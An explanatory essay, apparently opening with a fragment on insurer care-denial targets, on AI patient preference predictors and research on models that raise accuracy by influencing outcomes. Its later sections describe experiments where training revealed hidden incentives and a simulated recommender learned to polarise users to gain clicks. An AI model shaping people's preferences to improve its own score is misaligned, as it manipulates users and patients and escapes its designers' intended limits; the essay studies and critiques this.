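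This works only if the clinician actually makes the assessment. Prashant Vaishnava, a former medical director at another company that manages care for insurers, told Ross and Herman that a reviewer is responsible for everything in the file, whether it has two pages or 300. But when naviHealth employees complained about one physician's refusals, a supervisor replied that the reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". NaviHealth said it was unaware of such complaints and trains its reviewers to read all the documents.

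The people who set the targets also don't have a clinician's duty to her patient. A manager who lowers the permitted overrun from 3% to 1% makes no decision about any particular patient, so never has to justify one medically.

Appeals can expose some of the resulting mistakes, because an outside reviewer can examine the patient's condition and disagree with the insurer. Fast-track appeals against Medicare Advantage plans that had ended rehabilitation care rose from about 96,000 in 2020 to more than 227,000 in 2022, perhaps partly because more people had joined such plans. Former case managers at naviHealth said supervisors treated appeals as a sign of poor performance by the case manager. One said her supervisor told her to request new medical records as soon as a patient won, so the company could begin another review. The company said it sometimes refused care again because an obstacle to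 going home had been removed, or because it disagreed with the outside reviewer. A successful appeal is good evidence that the predicted date was too early, but it also lengthens the patient's stay, so it would have counted against the case manager under the 1% target.

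## Predicting what incapacitated patients want

The decision to continue life support depends on both the patient's chance of recovery and what she would accept. A comatose patient can't say whether she would endure six weeks on a ventilator for a small chance of going home, so somebody has to decide for her. The medical writer Stacey Kusterbeck quotes the bioethicist David Wendler as saying that, by some estimates, someone other than the patient makes more than 75% of end-of-life decisions. He thinks only about 20% of people have named someone to decide for them. For the rest, clinicians turn to the next of kin.

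Clinicians ask these surrogates to choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard known as substituted judgment. Researchers test surrogates by asking someone what care they would want in a hypothetical illness, and asking a relative to guess the answer. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025), citing a 2006 review, reports that surrogates' accuracy rarely exceeds 68%, even among close relatives. The task is also distressing. A guest on GeriPal, a podcast about geriatrics and palliative care, said that according to some data a quarter to a third of surrogates have symptoms of post-traumatic stress afterwards, sometimes for years.

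Most patients haven't recorded their treatment wishes in an advance directive before they lose the capacity to decide, so others have to guess. Directives may also help less than one would expect. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) cites a research summary that found no evidence that advance care planning influences end-of-life decisions or makes care more likely to match the patient's goals.

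### From population surveys to personal models

In 2014, Wendler and Annette Rid proposed a patient preference predictor. Researchers would ask many people which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, and look for correlations between their answers and characteristics such as age. For an unconscious 80-year-old, the prediction would be what similar people usually chose. Earp and colleagues say there is evidence that a predictor using only basic demographic data could be as accurate as a human surrogate.

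Critics objected that even an accurate prediction of this kind would fail to respect the patient as an individual. Sharadin, in *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable*, compares using one to sentencing an offender partly by how often people of the same race reoffend. Predictors that learn from medical records instead of surveys face a further difficulty. Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have an order against resuscitation, which *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* attributes both to historical mistrust and to cultural differences in what people want. A model trained on those orders cannot separate the effects of mistrust from differences in preference.

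Brian Earp and colleagues proposed the personalised version, P4, in 2024. Developers would fine-tune a large language model, or train it further, on one person's emails, social media posts, medical records or interviews. If the person later lost capacity, relatives and doctors could describe the medical situation to the model and ask what she would want. The model is supposed to predict the preferences she held when she could last decide for herself, and Earp and colleagues want people to use it alongside human surrogates.

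### How accurate the predictors are

The most relevant test so far is a prototype that Starke, Jox and colleagues described in the journal *NEJM AI* in 2025. It is personalised but uses other machine-learning methods than the P4's. Earp and colleagues report that its average accuracy reached 70.6%, which its developers consider at least as good as typical surrogates. (Starke and Jox had earlier been critics of the P4.)

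A lead of 2.6 percentage points over the usual figure for surrogates is small, and the two figures come from different people answering different questions. Accuracy also depends on how much people agree. If 65% of people would refuse resuscitation, a program that answers "refuse" for everyone is right 65% of the time. A personalised model's accuracy is evidence that it captures differences between individuals only if it is higher than that.

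Language models have reached similar accuracy. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* tested GPT-4 on choice experiments, in which people choose repeatedly between treatments with different features. Given some of a person's answers, GPT-4 predicted others correctly 70.5% of the time in one experiment and 69.9% in another. In a third, its accuracy rose from 53% with five sample answers to 64% with ten, and more than ten didn't help. It did best when the options differed most, which may also be when a relative could guess most easily. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, Gonzalez, Reed and Ozdemir ran a related test on 50 synthetic patients, whose answers they derived from real choices about cancer care. Real patients' answers may be less consistent.

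*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports less encouraging results for language models. Researchers showed models 20 of a person's decisions about who should receive a donated kidney, then asked them to predict that person's other decisions. The examples produced little or no systematic improvement. A small neural network trained on the same examples was right 82% of the time, or 76% in the version of the task that allowed for indecision. The examples therefore contained enough information to predict an individual's choices, but the language models made little or no use of it. Fine-tuning might work better than showing a model examples, and deciding who gets a kidney is different from deciding about one's own treatment.

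Earp and colleagues are more optimistic, partly because of a study that built simulations of 1,052 people from two-hour interviews. The simulations matched people's answers to a social survey about 85% as well as the people matched their own answers when they retook it two weeks later. Earp and colleagues suggest that "something like 85% accuracy" would be much better than most surrogates, but the study's 85% is relative to people's own consistency. If people repeat their own answers 80% of the time, the simulations match only 68% of their answers, which is no better than a surrogate. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, adds that these simulations were given the whole interview when they answered. She expects a model fine-tuned on years of emails and posts to do worse.

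The predictions may also depend on the question's wording. Sharadin points out that politeness, punctuation and choice of words can change a language model's answer substantially, and that different models respond to different wordings. He also thinks that Earp and colleagues move too quickly from the fact that language models predict text to the hope that they can predict medical preferences. Climate models also make predictions, but not about whether a patient wants surgery. Earp and colleagues reply that the only way to find out how well a P4 works is to build and test one.

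### Sharadin's argument against testing on patients

Sharadin thinks that, as things stand, ethics committees should not allow those tests to involve patients. His argument applies to any preference predictor trained by machine learning, even a very accurate one, whether it learns from surveys or from one person's emails.

Training normally doesn't restrict how predictions come to be correct. A model that predicts preferences could therefore score better because it has learned more about what people want, or because people have come to want what it predicts.

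The argument then requires that predictions can change preferences. Sharadin cites research on nudging, which shows that the order of options, or an irrelevant extra option, can affect what people choose. He also cites the mere exposure effect, the tendency to like things more after encountering them. A music service that predicts you will like a song plays it to you more often, so you may come to like it. Sharadin regards a preference predictor as a similar system that recommends treatments. The comparison is loose, since a song may play fifty times while a patient might hear a prediction about surgery once. But he also thinks that simply telling people they prefer something makes them somewhat more likely to prefer it.

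In his commentary on the P4, Sharadin adds that some preferences are easier to predict than others. For example, suppose 60 of 100 people want comfort care, 40 want intensive treatment, and a model can't distinguish the two groups. If it predicts comfort care for everyone, its accuracy is 60%. If hearing the prediction then persuades 10 of the 40 to choose comfort care, its accuracy rises to 70%, although it still can't distinguish the groups. This 10-point gain is almost four times the prototype's lead over surrogates.

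Sharadin's moral premise is that nobody may shape a patient's preferences to make a model more accurate, because accuracy can't outweigh the value of leaving those preferences alone. Sharadin doesn't object to all preference shaping, though. If moving to Mexico City gives you a taste for cilantro, nobody has wronged you. Even in medicine, where people generally treat a patient's preferences as sacrosanct, a doctor may try to persuade a Christian Scientist to accept a blood transfusion, because the patient's health can sometimes outweigh the value of leaving her preferences alone.

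In his dialogue, the doctor with the gruesome pictures has no medical excuse, because radiation and surgery are equally effective for this patient. Her only complaint is that "you're killing Happy Patient's accuracy score" (Happy Patient is the model). She also offers him statistics about deaths during surgery. This would be an ordinary part of informed consent if she gave them to every patient, but her reason for offering them makes it wrong.

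A hospital can deal with this doctor by ensuring that she gains nothing from the model's accuracy. Sharadin also wants proof that the model itself has no incentive to shape what patients want, but he says machine-learning researchers have no way to provide it. He concludes that until they can, ethics committees should block research on these predictors if it involves patients, and hospitals shouldn't use them.

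#### Shaping as a means and as a side effect

Sharadin objects to shaping patients' preferences as a means of improving a predictor's accuracy, but he accepts influence on them as a side effect. If anyone uses the predictions, some patients will hear them and a few will change their minds, which may make the model more accurate.

This distinction is clear for the doctor, because she has purposes, but it is hard to apply to a model. A prediction that nudges a patient towards the predicted treatment raises the model's score. In the machine-learning sense of "incentive" that Sharadin adopts, this alone gives the model an incentive to make that prediction, even when the nudge is the kind of side effect he accepts. The proof he asks for would therefore rule out predictors that he says are permissible.

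We can keep the distinction by asking whether the model makes its predictions partly because of their influence. Suppose developers train a model on survey answers from 2020 and never update it. If a patient hears its prediction in 2026 and becomes more inclined to agree with it, her reaction is a side effect, because it played no part in producing the prediction. But if the developers keep retraining the model on the answers of people who have heard its predictions, training could come to favour predictions that persuade people, though whether this happens in practice is a separate question.

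A hospital could produce the same result by choosing between models. Sharadin counts at least five ways of building a P4 in the original proposal, and expects them to give different predictions for the same patient. If a hospital tries all five and keeps the one that patients agree with most often after hearing its predictions, it may unintentionally select the model that most influences patients' answers instead of the one that best identifies what they already wanted.

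### What an unconscious patient already wanted

A simple objection to all this is that a prediction about an unconscious patient comes too late to change what she wanted. Suppose Maria told her sister in March that she would refuse a long period on a ventilator. In June she is unconscious, and a P4 wrongly predicts that she would accept one. If the doctors follow the prediction, they will treat her against her wishes. But acting on it can't make it true, because nothing anyone does in June can change what Maria wanted in March.

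In this respect, predicting a past preference is more like diagnosing pneumonia from an X-ray than forecasting a death. The patient in Sharadin's dialogue, by contrast, is awake and able to choose, so his doctor can ask him instead of relying on a prediction. The dialogue shows that it would be wrong to shape a patient's preferences to make a prediction more accurate, but it doesn't show that a predictor for unconscious patients could do this. Sharadin says that a prediction shapes preferences only if it reaches the patient in some way.

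Earp and colleagues could have given this answer, since they define the P4's target as the preferences a patient held when last autonomous. Their 2026 review is meant to evaluate every published criticism that they know of, but it doesn't discuss preference shaping. It cites Sharadin's commentary only for his worry about the wording of questions, and it doesn't cite *Predicting and Preferring*.

The objection is weaker if Maria never thought about ventilators. The P4 then has to predict what she would have said if someone had asked her in March. Events in June still can't change that answer, but because she never gave it, the people around her have more freedom to decide afterwards what it would have been.

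Earp and colleagues add to that freedom when they say what the P4 should predict. They want it to identify the treatment that fits the patient's deeper values, even if she would have refused that treatment, for example only because of a morbid fear of needles. This aim is humane, but it makes errors easier to explain away. When a prediction conflicts with something the patient said, a defender of the model can attribute her words to fear or a bad day and count the prediction as correct. This changes the verdict on the prediction without changing her preference, as when Ana's teacher marks an adequate essay generously.

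### Where shaping can still enter

The objection about timing applies when people consult the predictor only after the patient has lost capacity, and researchers check it only against what she said before anyone saw a prediction. Several proposed uses do not meet these conditions.

#### Predictions that competent people see

Researchers have to test a predictor on people who can say what they want. If participants see the predictions before stating their preferences, some may agree because of what they have just read. Asking for their preferences first prevents this.

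Developers also want competent people to use these tools for themselves. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a National University of Singapore tool that suggests treatments, shows the values behind each suggestion, and points out inconsistencies in what the user has said. It reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype. This figure is stronger evidence of accuracy if participants answered before seeing the suggestions, which could otherwise have influenced their answers.

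Pointing out inconsistencies can help people think. Suppose a man says that living as long as possible matters most to him, but also that he would refuse dialysis. When the tool flags the conflict, he decides he would accept dialysis after all. He may now understand his own wishes better. He is also easier to predict, because his answers follow from a single stated value. The tool's accuracy would improve whether he changed his answer after careful thought or only because the tool made it look like a mistake.

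It would be more worrying if the underlying language model leaned towards one kind of treatment, because it could then nudge thousands of users in the same direction. Developers can check for this. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) gave four language models clinical cases with no stated patient preferences, and had each model score its recommendation from 1 for the most conservative treatment to 5 for the most aggressive. It then added patient preferences, such as valuing quality of life over length of life. The scores from the cases without preferences show any default leaning in each model.

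#### Advance directives that the model drafts

Some commentators have suggested that a P4 could fill in a person's advance directive for her to edit or approve. Earp and colleagues welcome the idea because it could lead more people to complete a directive. The objection about timing doesn't apply here, since the person sees the prediction while she can still change her mind, and her signature makes it the official record of what she wanted.

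Suppose a model drafts directives for 100 people and gets 70 of them right. Of the 30 people with a wrong draft, 20 correct it and 10 sign it unchanged, either because they miss the error or because the draft sounds reasonable. The drafts now match 80 of the signed directives, although only 70 were right. If developers train the next version on signed directives, it will learn those 10 mistakes as if they were real preferences. Some of the 10 people may also come to hold the view they signed, in which case the prediction will have changed what they want.

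Even so, 90 of the 100 people have directives that match what they wanted. Surrogates who are right 68% of the time would have been wrong about 32 of these people. A hospital could reasonably prefer the drafted directives, particularly if it asked people a few of the most important questions before showing them the draft.

#### What relatives and carers report

A daughter who learns that a P4 expects her mother to refuse treatment may start to remember her mother's remarks differently, without being aware of the change. Earp and colleagues note that human memory is reconstructive and changes over time, and they count it as an advantage of the model that its stored information stays the same. But because memory is reconstructive, the prediction can influence the daughter's account. If the hospital then treats that account as independent confirmation, it is partly counting the same prediction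 twice.

Other critics of the P4 worry that families would find a definite, numerical answer hard to resist, or would feel they had to justify disagreeing with it. Earp and colleagues reply that families could choose not to use it, and that doctors already expect them to give reasons for their views. They add that disagreement could helpfully prompt a surrogate to ask whether she is arguing for what her mother wanted or for what she wants herself. But surrogates who agree with the model wouldn't face that question, so if it changed anyone's mind, it would tend to move them towards the prediction. Asking surrogates for their own view first would preserve a record of what they thought before the model influenced them.

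An anonymous reviewer of the 2026 paper made the related point that even an optional P4 could make surrogates feel obliged to use it, and that its influence might become widespread and hard to measure. Earp and colleagues agree that this could happen and propose starting with small studies that would collect data on whether people feel pressure to defer to the model.

Some patients who can't make their own decisions, such as many people with dementia, can still express likes and dislikes. Earp and colleagues say that carers should ask about these, partly because the answers may be clues to what the patient wanted earlier. But a nurse who has read the model's prediction might ask, "You don't want to go back to the hospital, do you?" and record a nod as evidence that the prediction was right.

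#### What patients say after they recover

Earp and colleagues suggest comparing some predictions with what patients say after they recover. But if the model predicts that a patient would refuse treatment and doctors withhold it, she will often die, so nobody can ask her. If the model predicts that she would accept treatment, the treatment itself may change her view.

Suppose a model predicts that 100 patients would accept life support, and it is right about 70 of them. Doctors treat all 100, and half recover, both among the 70 who would have accepted and among the 30 who would have refused. Researchers can therefore interview 35 patients from the first group and 15 from the second. Of those 15, perhaps 10 are now so glad to be alive that they say they would have wanted the treatment. The model then appears to be right about 45 of the 50 survivors, or 90%, although its real accuracy was 70%.

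Their gladness is a good reason to think the treatment benefited them, but poor evidence of what they wanted beforehand. Earp and colleagues acknowledge that a serious illness can change people's preferences so deeply that they may later answer differently. The problem would be worst if developers measured success by what Sharadin calls "post-hoc approval of choice", because patients' tendency to approve of whatever had kept them alive would then directly raise the model's score.

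### Who should bear the burden of proof

Sharadin's conclusion is too broad if it covers every study that involves patients. In a study where participants answer before seeing any prediction, the model can't improve its score by shaping their answers. Researchers can guarantee this through study design, without a general method for inspecting a model's incentives. His demand for assurance is much more reasonable for a tool that talks to competent patients for months and then learns from what they say.

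What would happen without the predictor also matters. Surrogates make mistakes too, and they influence the patients whose wishes they later report, yet ethics committees do not require proof that they had no incentive to do so. A son who has told his father for years that no sensible person would want to be on a ventilator may later be asked what his father would want, and report the opinion he helped to create. He may also have an interest in the answer, because he is exhausted by caring for his father or expects to inherit the house.

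Delay would harm some patients if predictors turn out to help. Suppose surrogates working alone misjudge the wishes of 32 patients in 100, and surrogates who also consult a predictor misjudge 25. Banning the predictor would then leave seven more patients in every 100 with a decision they wouldn't have wanted. Ethics committees normally ask whether researchers have minimised the risks and whether the likely benefits justify the remaining ones, which is a lower standard than the proof Sharadin wants.

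There are still reasons to hold a model to a stricter standard than a son. He influences one patient, while a popular model could push a whole population's preferences in the same direction, and this would be hard to notice because the model's predictions would come true. A company that makes a predictor also has a financial interest in its published accuracy, unlike a relative making a guess. The 2026 review discloses that Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, one of its eleven authors, is the founder and owner of a company called Patient Preference Predictors. That is a reason for someone other than the developer to measure how much the predictions influence people, though it doesn't make the review's arguments wrong.

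In his commentary, Sharadin instead proposes giving people very strong incentives to write advance directives, for instance by requiring one for publicly subsidised non-emergency care. More people would then state their own wishes. But people who have to complete a form before they can see a doctor may not think about it carefully, and they would be likely to use a model that could fill it in for them.

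### Treating the prediction as evidence

Makins (2024), in *Algorithms Advise, Humans Decide*, argues that much of the disagreement about preference predictors comes from confusing prediction with decision-making. He considers three prominent objections and concludes that they count only against letting the predictor make the decision alone, and that they support using it as one source of evidence for the people who decide. If a P4 predicts that a patient would refuse surgery, her family and doctors could weigh the prediction against what she said last year.

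This is a good reply to the complaint that a statistic shouldn't determine how doctors treat an individual. It doesn't answer the worry about shaping, because a prediction used as evidence can still influence the people who read it, and may even influence more of them. If a computer decided for an unconscious patient by itself, it might well be wrong, but it wouldn't affect anyone's memory of what she used to say. Makins's approach rightly brings relatives and doctors back into the decision, so it's important to find out what they thought before they saw the prediction.

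### Retrieving the patient's own words

Marchegiani proposes doing without the prediction. She argues that if a patient's emails and messages contain evidence of her wishes, her family and doctors would do better to read it directly. If they contain none, the P4 will rely on patterns learned from other people's writing, and its answer may sound like the patient without reflecting her views. The P4 would then be no more personal than the population predictor it was meant to improve on, and more misleading, because people would believe the answer came from the patient.

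Fine-tuning also discards information that a family would want. Earp and colleagues quote an example in which a P4 explains its prediction by citing an email that a man called John wrote on 6 June 1990. John was sad that his friend's father couldn't communicate after a stroke, and said he would never want to be kept alive like that. Marchegiani objects that once such an email becomes training data, the model no longer retains when John wrote it, to whom, or whether he was serious. His family might give it little weight if they knew he wrote it decades ago in a moment of grief.

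Her alternative, the Patient Preference Retriever, would search the patient's records for passages that bear on the decision. It would use vector search, which represents passages as lists of numbers so that a computer can match them by meaning even when their wording differs. A search about ventilators could find a message about "being hooked up to machines". The retriever would show each passage word for word, with its date, source and context, and sort the passages into those for and against a treatment. The next of kin would then decide with the clinicians.

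The dilemma is slightly too simple, because evidence comes in degrees. A woman may never have mentioned life support but may have left hundreds of small clues in how she wrote about risk, pain, religion and her mother's last illness. A model might use these to predict her wishes better than her family could after reading a dozen of the most relevant passages. But it would have to rely on what such clues usually mean in other people, which Marchegiani would regard as a return to population statistics. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much accuracy one would give up for an answer based only on the patient's own words.

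The retriever largely avoids Sharadin's problem because it makes no claim about what the patient wants, so no such claim can come true. It could still influence the family. Listing ten passages against treatment before two in favour will leave a different impression from listing the two first, and if developers judged the system by how often families found its results helpful, they could end up rewarding whatever made the decision feel easy. But the family could at least read the passages and argue about them. If a patient left nothing relevant, the retriever should return no passages, and her relatives would have to guess.

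## Whether a model trained for accuracy gains by changing its target

Sharadin's worry about preference predictors assumes that a model trained for accuracy will improve its score by changing the world as readily as by matching it. This assumption combines three claims: that influencing people would raise the model's score, that training can find this strategy, and that the trained model then uses it.

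Suppose a music service's predictions would be more accurate if all its listeners liked the same few songs. If the developers train the model once on last year's listening records, it can't learn this, because the records don't show what would happen if the service played those songs constantly. If they train it on listeners' continuing reactions, it could learn this, but it might still not exploit it, perhaps because it has too little data to identify which songs would catch on.

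*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) distinguishes between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed if a program with enough capacity and training would learn the behaviour more often than by chance, and otherwise it is hidden. It is pursued if the program behaves that way, which doesn't imply that the program wants anything. Sharadin's definition of "incentive", taken from this paper, covers only whether an incentive is present.

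### A forecast that moves its own target

Developers normally judge a model by its average loss on a fixed set of cases. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, drop the assumption that the cases are fixed. They write θ for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results when people act on the model's predictions. The model's performative risk is its expected loss on those cases:

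PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], where z is drawn from D(θ)

Here z is a case, including its outcome, and ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss on it. The parameters θ appear twice because they can change the score in both of the ways Sharadin describes. They determine the predictions, and they affect the outcomes through D(θ).

A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower loss on the cases that this one produces. A stable model is a fixed point of retraining, because retraining leaves it unchanged. A model's performative risk is its loss on the cases that it would itself produce, and a model with the lowest performative risk is performatively optimal.

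For example, suppose a crowdfunding site displays each project's chance of reaching its funding goal. The projects are all alike, and backers prefer projects that look likely to succeed. Displaying a forecast p makes the chance of success 0.1 + 0.8p, so 82% of projects succeed if the site displays 90%, and 18% succeed if it displays 10%. The expected Brier loss is the chance of success times (1 − p)², plus the chance of failure times p². This simplifies to 0.1 + 0.6p(1 − p).

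The only fixed point is 50%, the solution to p = 0.1 + 0.8p. Half the projects then succeed, so the forecast is perfectly calibrated, but its expected loss is 0.25, the highest of any forecast. The lowest loss is 0.10, which the site can get by displaying either 0% or 100%. Both forecasts are wrong by ten percentage points, since 10% of projects succeed when the site displays 0% and 90% succeed when it displays 100%. Their loss is still lower because the outcomes are more predictable than they are at 50%.

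Suppose the site starts with a forecast of 90% and regularly retrains its model on the latest results. 82% of projects succeed, so the new forecast is 82%. On the old projects, this would have reduced the loss from 0.154 to 0.148. But once the site displays 82%, fewer new projects succeed, and the loss rises to 0.189. The next forecast is 75.6%, with a loss of 0.211. Each retraining moves the forecast a fifth of the remaining distance toward 50%, where the loss is highest.

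A program that accounts for its own influence moves the other way. At 90%, lowering the forecast by one point brings it closer to the current success rate, which reduces the loss by about 0.0016, but also makes success less likely, which increases the loss by about 0.0064. The program therefore raises the forecast until it reaches 100%. If it starts below 50%, it moves to zero instead. Both forecasts end with the same score, although nine times as many projects succeed at 100% as at zero.

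*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that in general neither stability nor optimality implies the other. In *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic point out that stable models can be far from optimal, and develop methods that minimise performative risk directly. "Optimal" here means only that the model gets the best score. On the crowdfunding site, the optimal model would tell backers either that every project is certain to succeed or that every project is certain to fail.

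The site's developers also couldn't tell from its records that a better score was available. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes a stable predictor as one that can't be shown to be suboptimal using the data it induces. If the site displays 50% and half the projects succeed, the records give the developers no reason to change the forecast.

The gap between the optimal forecast and the stable one depends on how strongly people react. In examples of this kind, the lowest loss has to be at a forecast of 0% or 100% only if each extra percentage point in the forecast adds more than half a point to the chance of success. A weaker reaction may lead only to mild exaggeration. In a version of an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the chance of success is 0.65 + 0.1p, where p is the forecast. Retraining settles at a forecast of about 72%. The loss is lowest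 at a forecast of 75%, which leads to 72.5% of projects succeeding. The two losses differ by less than 0.001, so a program would gain very little from its influence.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models must be close together when the loss is well behaved and the data depend only weakly on the model. For the original crowdfunding example, their guarantee allows a gap of up to 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it barely limits how far apart the two models can be.

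### What each training method can discover

The gain from influence is available on the crowdfunding site however the developers train the model, but not every method can discover it.

| Training method | Where the forecast ends | Expected loss when displayed |
|---|---|---|
| Once, on old records with 30% success | 30% | 0.226 |
| Periodic retraining on new results | 50% | 0.25 |
| Repeated selection among deployed models | 0% or 100% | 0.10 |
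| Reinforcement learning on the displayed forecast's score | 0% or 100% | 0.10 |

#### Supervised learning on a fixed dataset

In supervised learning, developers adjust a model until its predictions fit recorded outcomes. Suppose 30% of projects on a crowdfunding site succeeded before the site displayed forecasts. A model trained on those records forecasts 30%, and nothing in its training depends on how backers will react. Displaying the forecast then raises the success rate to 34%, but training didn't select the forecast for that effect.

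This protects against a search for ways to influence outcomes, but the records may already reflect earlier self-fulfilling predictions, as they do for coma patients.

#### Periodic retraining

Retraining also treats the outcomes as fixed. It finds the forecast that best fits the projects that succeeded but does not account for how many would have succeeded under a different forecast, so it moves away from the better scores on the crowdfunding site.

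Retraining can still end at an extreme forecast if people react differently. If doctors withdraw life support from every comatose patient with a poor forecast, they all die, and the retrained model predicts that such patients have no chance of recovery. That forecast is stable, and it is also optimal because its loss is zero, although no step in the training rewarded the model for influencing outcomes.

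Sometimes retraining never settles. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the event never happens if the forecast is at least 50% and always happens if it is lower. A traffic app could work like this if drivers avoid any road where it predicts a jam and crowd onto any road it predicts will be clear. Retraining would then alternate forever between forecasting a jam with certainty and forecasting a clear road. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss is well behaved and people's reactions are mild enough, as they are on the crowdfunding site.

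#### Selection among deployed models

Suppose a company tries three models on similar groups of projects. The models forecast 30%, 50% and 80%, and their losses are 0.226, 0.25 and 0.196. The company keeps the 80% model and tests it against variants that forecast 70% and 90%. The 90% model has the lowest loss, 0.154. If the company continues, it will end up displaying a forecast of 100%.

The company could do this without knowing that forecasts affect backers. It only has to compare how the models score after deployment and keep the best one. A hospital would be doing the same thing if it tried several preference predictors and kept the one patients agreed with most often.

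#### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions, and training makes those followed by higher rewards more likely. If the reward is the accuracy of each displayed forecast, it includes the effect of the display on the outcome. A program that usually displays 90% and occasionally tries 92% will earn a slightly higher reward with 92%, so training will raise the forecast. This happens even if the program makes only one forecast per project and never plans ahead.

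### Testing for hidden incentives

Krueger and colleagues built two simple tests to find out when a change in the training method reveals an incentive that the designers meant to keep hidden.

In the supervised test, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers. Both average zero, so the intended answer is zero for each. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for one, the other is exactly zero in the next round. Suppose each number normally has a variance of 1. Predicting zero for both gives an average total squared error of 2. Predicting just over 0.5 for one raises that number's error from 1 to 1.25 but removes the other's error in the next round, so the average total falls to 1.25. A program fails the test to the extent that it exploits this effect.

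Programs trained in the ordinary way almost always passed. Each training step reduced the error in the current round, and predicting 0.5 increases that error.

The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many programs in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth. Krueger and colleagues call this an outer loop because it selects among programs that each learn in an inner loop. When the population was large, programs often failed the test, even though the formula for measuring error hadn't changed. The outer loop compared the programs' errors in the last round of each interval. That round was easier to predict for a program that had happened to predict more than 0.5 in the round before, so the outer loop was more likely to copy that program.

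The other test uses a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round, but cooperating adds a full point to the next round's reward. A program averages −0.5 if it always defects and zero if it always cooperates. The researchers set the programs to consider only the immediate reward, so they were supposed to defect. Cooperation would show that training had responded to the program's influence on its own later circumstances.

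Programs without an outer loop passed again. Those with population-based training failed more often when the population was larger or selection was more frequent. Some failed even when selection happened after every round, and an outer loop that rewards long-term results can't explain those failures. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a program that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so it tends to earn more in the current round and gets copied.

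To test this, the researchers removed the outer loop and used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the value of each action, again set to ignore future rewards. In three of five runs, the program still cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time. When it was mostly cooperating, each cooperative choice usually followed another, so cooperation appeared to earn about as much reward as defection. Developers therefore can't assume that a program will ignore its long-term influence just because they set the training method to count only immediate rewards.

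Moving the programs between copies of the environment, so that one program's earlier choices benefited another, reduced most failures to nearly the ordinary level. This supports the explanation that programs had been benefiting from conditions they had created.

#### A toy news site

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site whose model predicts which type of article each visitor will click. Seeing an article at the top of the site makes visitors more interested in similar articles. Visitors return more often if they like the top article and less often if they don't. The site's audience can therefore become easier to predict, both because visitors' interests change and because the site loses visitors whose clicks are hard to predict.

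Over 20 trials with 20 programs each, population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. After a few hundred rounds, usually only one type of reader remained. Once accuracy exceeded 60%, programs trained this way caused more change than equally accurate ordinary programs. Below that level they caused less, perhaps because only fairly accurate programs could benefit from the incentive.

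The experiment shows that a selection process can increase changes in readers' interests without altering the measure of accuracy. It can't show that real news sites change their readers' interests, because the researchers built the influence into the simulation, and ordinary programs changed readers too. Moving programs between environments didn't work well in this experiment.

### Whether training is indifferent to means

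Sharadin is right that the score doesn't depend on how a model became accurate. A Brier loss of 0.10 is the same whether the model has learned to identify which projects will succeed or has made their success more predictable. But he also says that this kind of training doesn't typically restrict how a model becomes more accurate. It does, through what each adjustment responds to. On the crowdfunding site, retraining moves the forecast from 90% to 50%, even though a forecast of 100% would have scored much better by influencing the outcome. A method that didn't restrict how the score improved would have moved the forecast to 100%.

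Krueger and colleagues draw the same distinction, arguing that the performance measure specifies the goal, while the choice of learning algorithm helps specify the permitted means. Their experiments show that an incentive can be present without affecting what a program learns.

Sharadin writes in his commentary on the personalised predictor that recommendation systems "aim only to maximize their predictive accuracy", but many of them maximise something else, such as clicks or time spent on a site. A recommender could raise engagement by showing people content that surprises them, which might make their next choice harder to predict. Evidence that recommenders change users therefore doesn't automatically support a claim about models trained for accuracy.

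A weaker version of the premise is much more plausible. Developers may not know whether their training method can exploit influence, and a routine change can make it do so. In the supervised test, the programs behaved as intended until the researchers added a selection step. Some of the Q-learning programs behaved in ways their settings were supposed to prevent.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) uses a method that can, in some cases, rule out an incentive for a model to shape preferences, although Sharadin cites the paper to support his claim that researchers can't yet show that a model has no such incentive. The method is to draw a diagram of what affects what. A model can gain by changing someone's preferences only if there is a path from the model's output to those preferences, and from there to its score.

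No such path exists in a study whose participants state their preferences before anyone sees a prediction. The path does exist if the model is rewarded for what people do after reading its predictions, but the diagram can't show whether training would exploit it.

### Simulated recommenders

Kasirzadeh and Evans define "user tampering" as a recommender changing people's opinions to gain more engagement later. They call tampering learnable if it would raise the expected reward. They say a recommender exploits tampering only if its recommendations differ from those the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. This excludes cases in which users change only as a side effect of being shown what they already like.

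The simulation has five users, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. A Q-learning program recommends 30 articles to each user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time, and earns a reward for every click. The strongly left-wing user initially has a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking a centrist or right-wing one. Showing left-wing or right-wing users an article from the opposing side makes them more likely to click on their own side's articles later, up to a maximum of 75%. This assumption is based on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views can increase polarisation.

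The program learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what a left-wing user liked. It then recommended mostly right-wing articles, which the user rarely clicked, before returning to left-wing ones for the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It couldn't polarise the centrist user, so it gave that user centrist articles. It used the same strategy on politically committed users it hadn't encountered in training.

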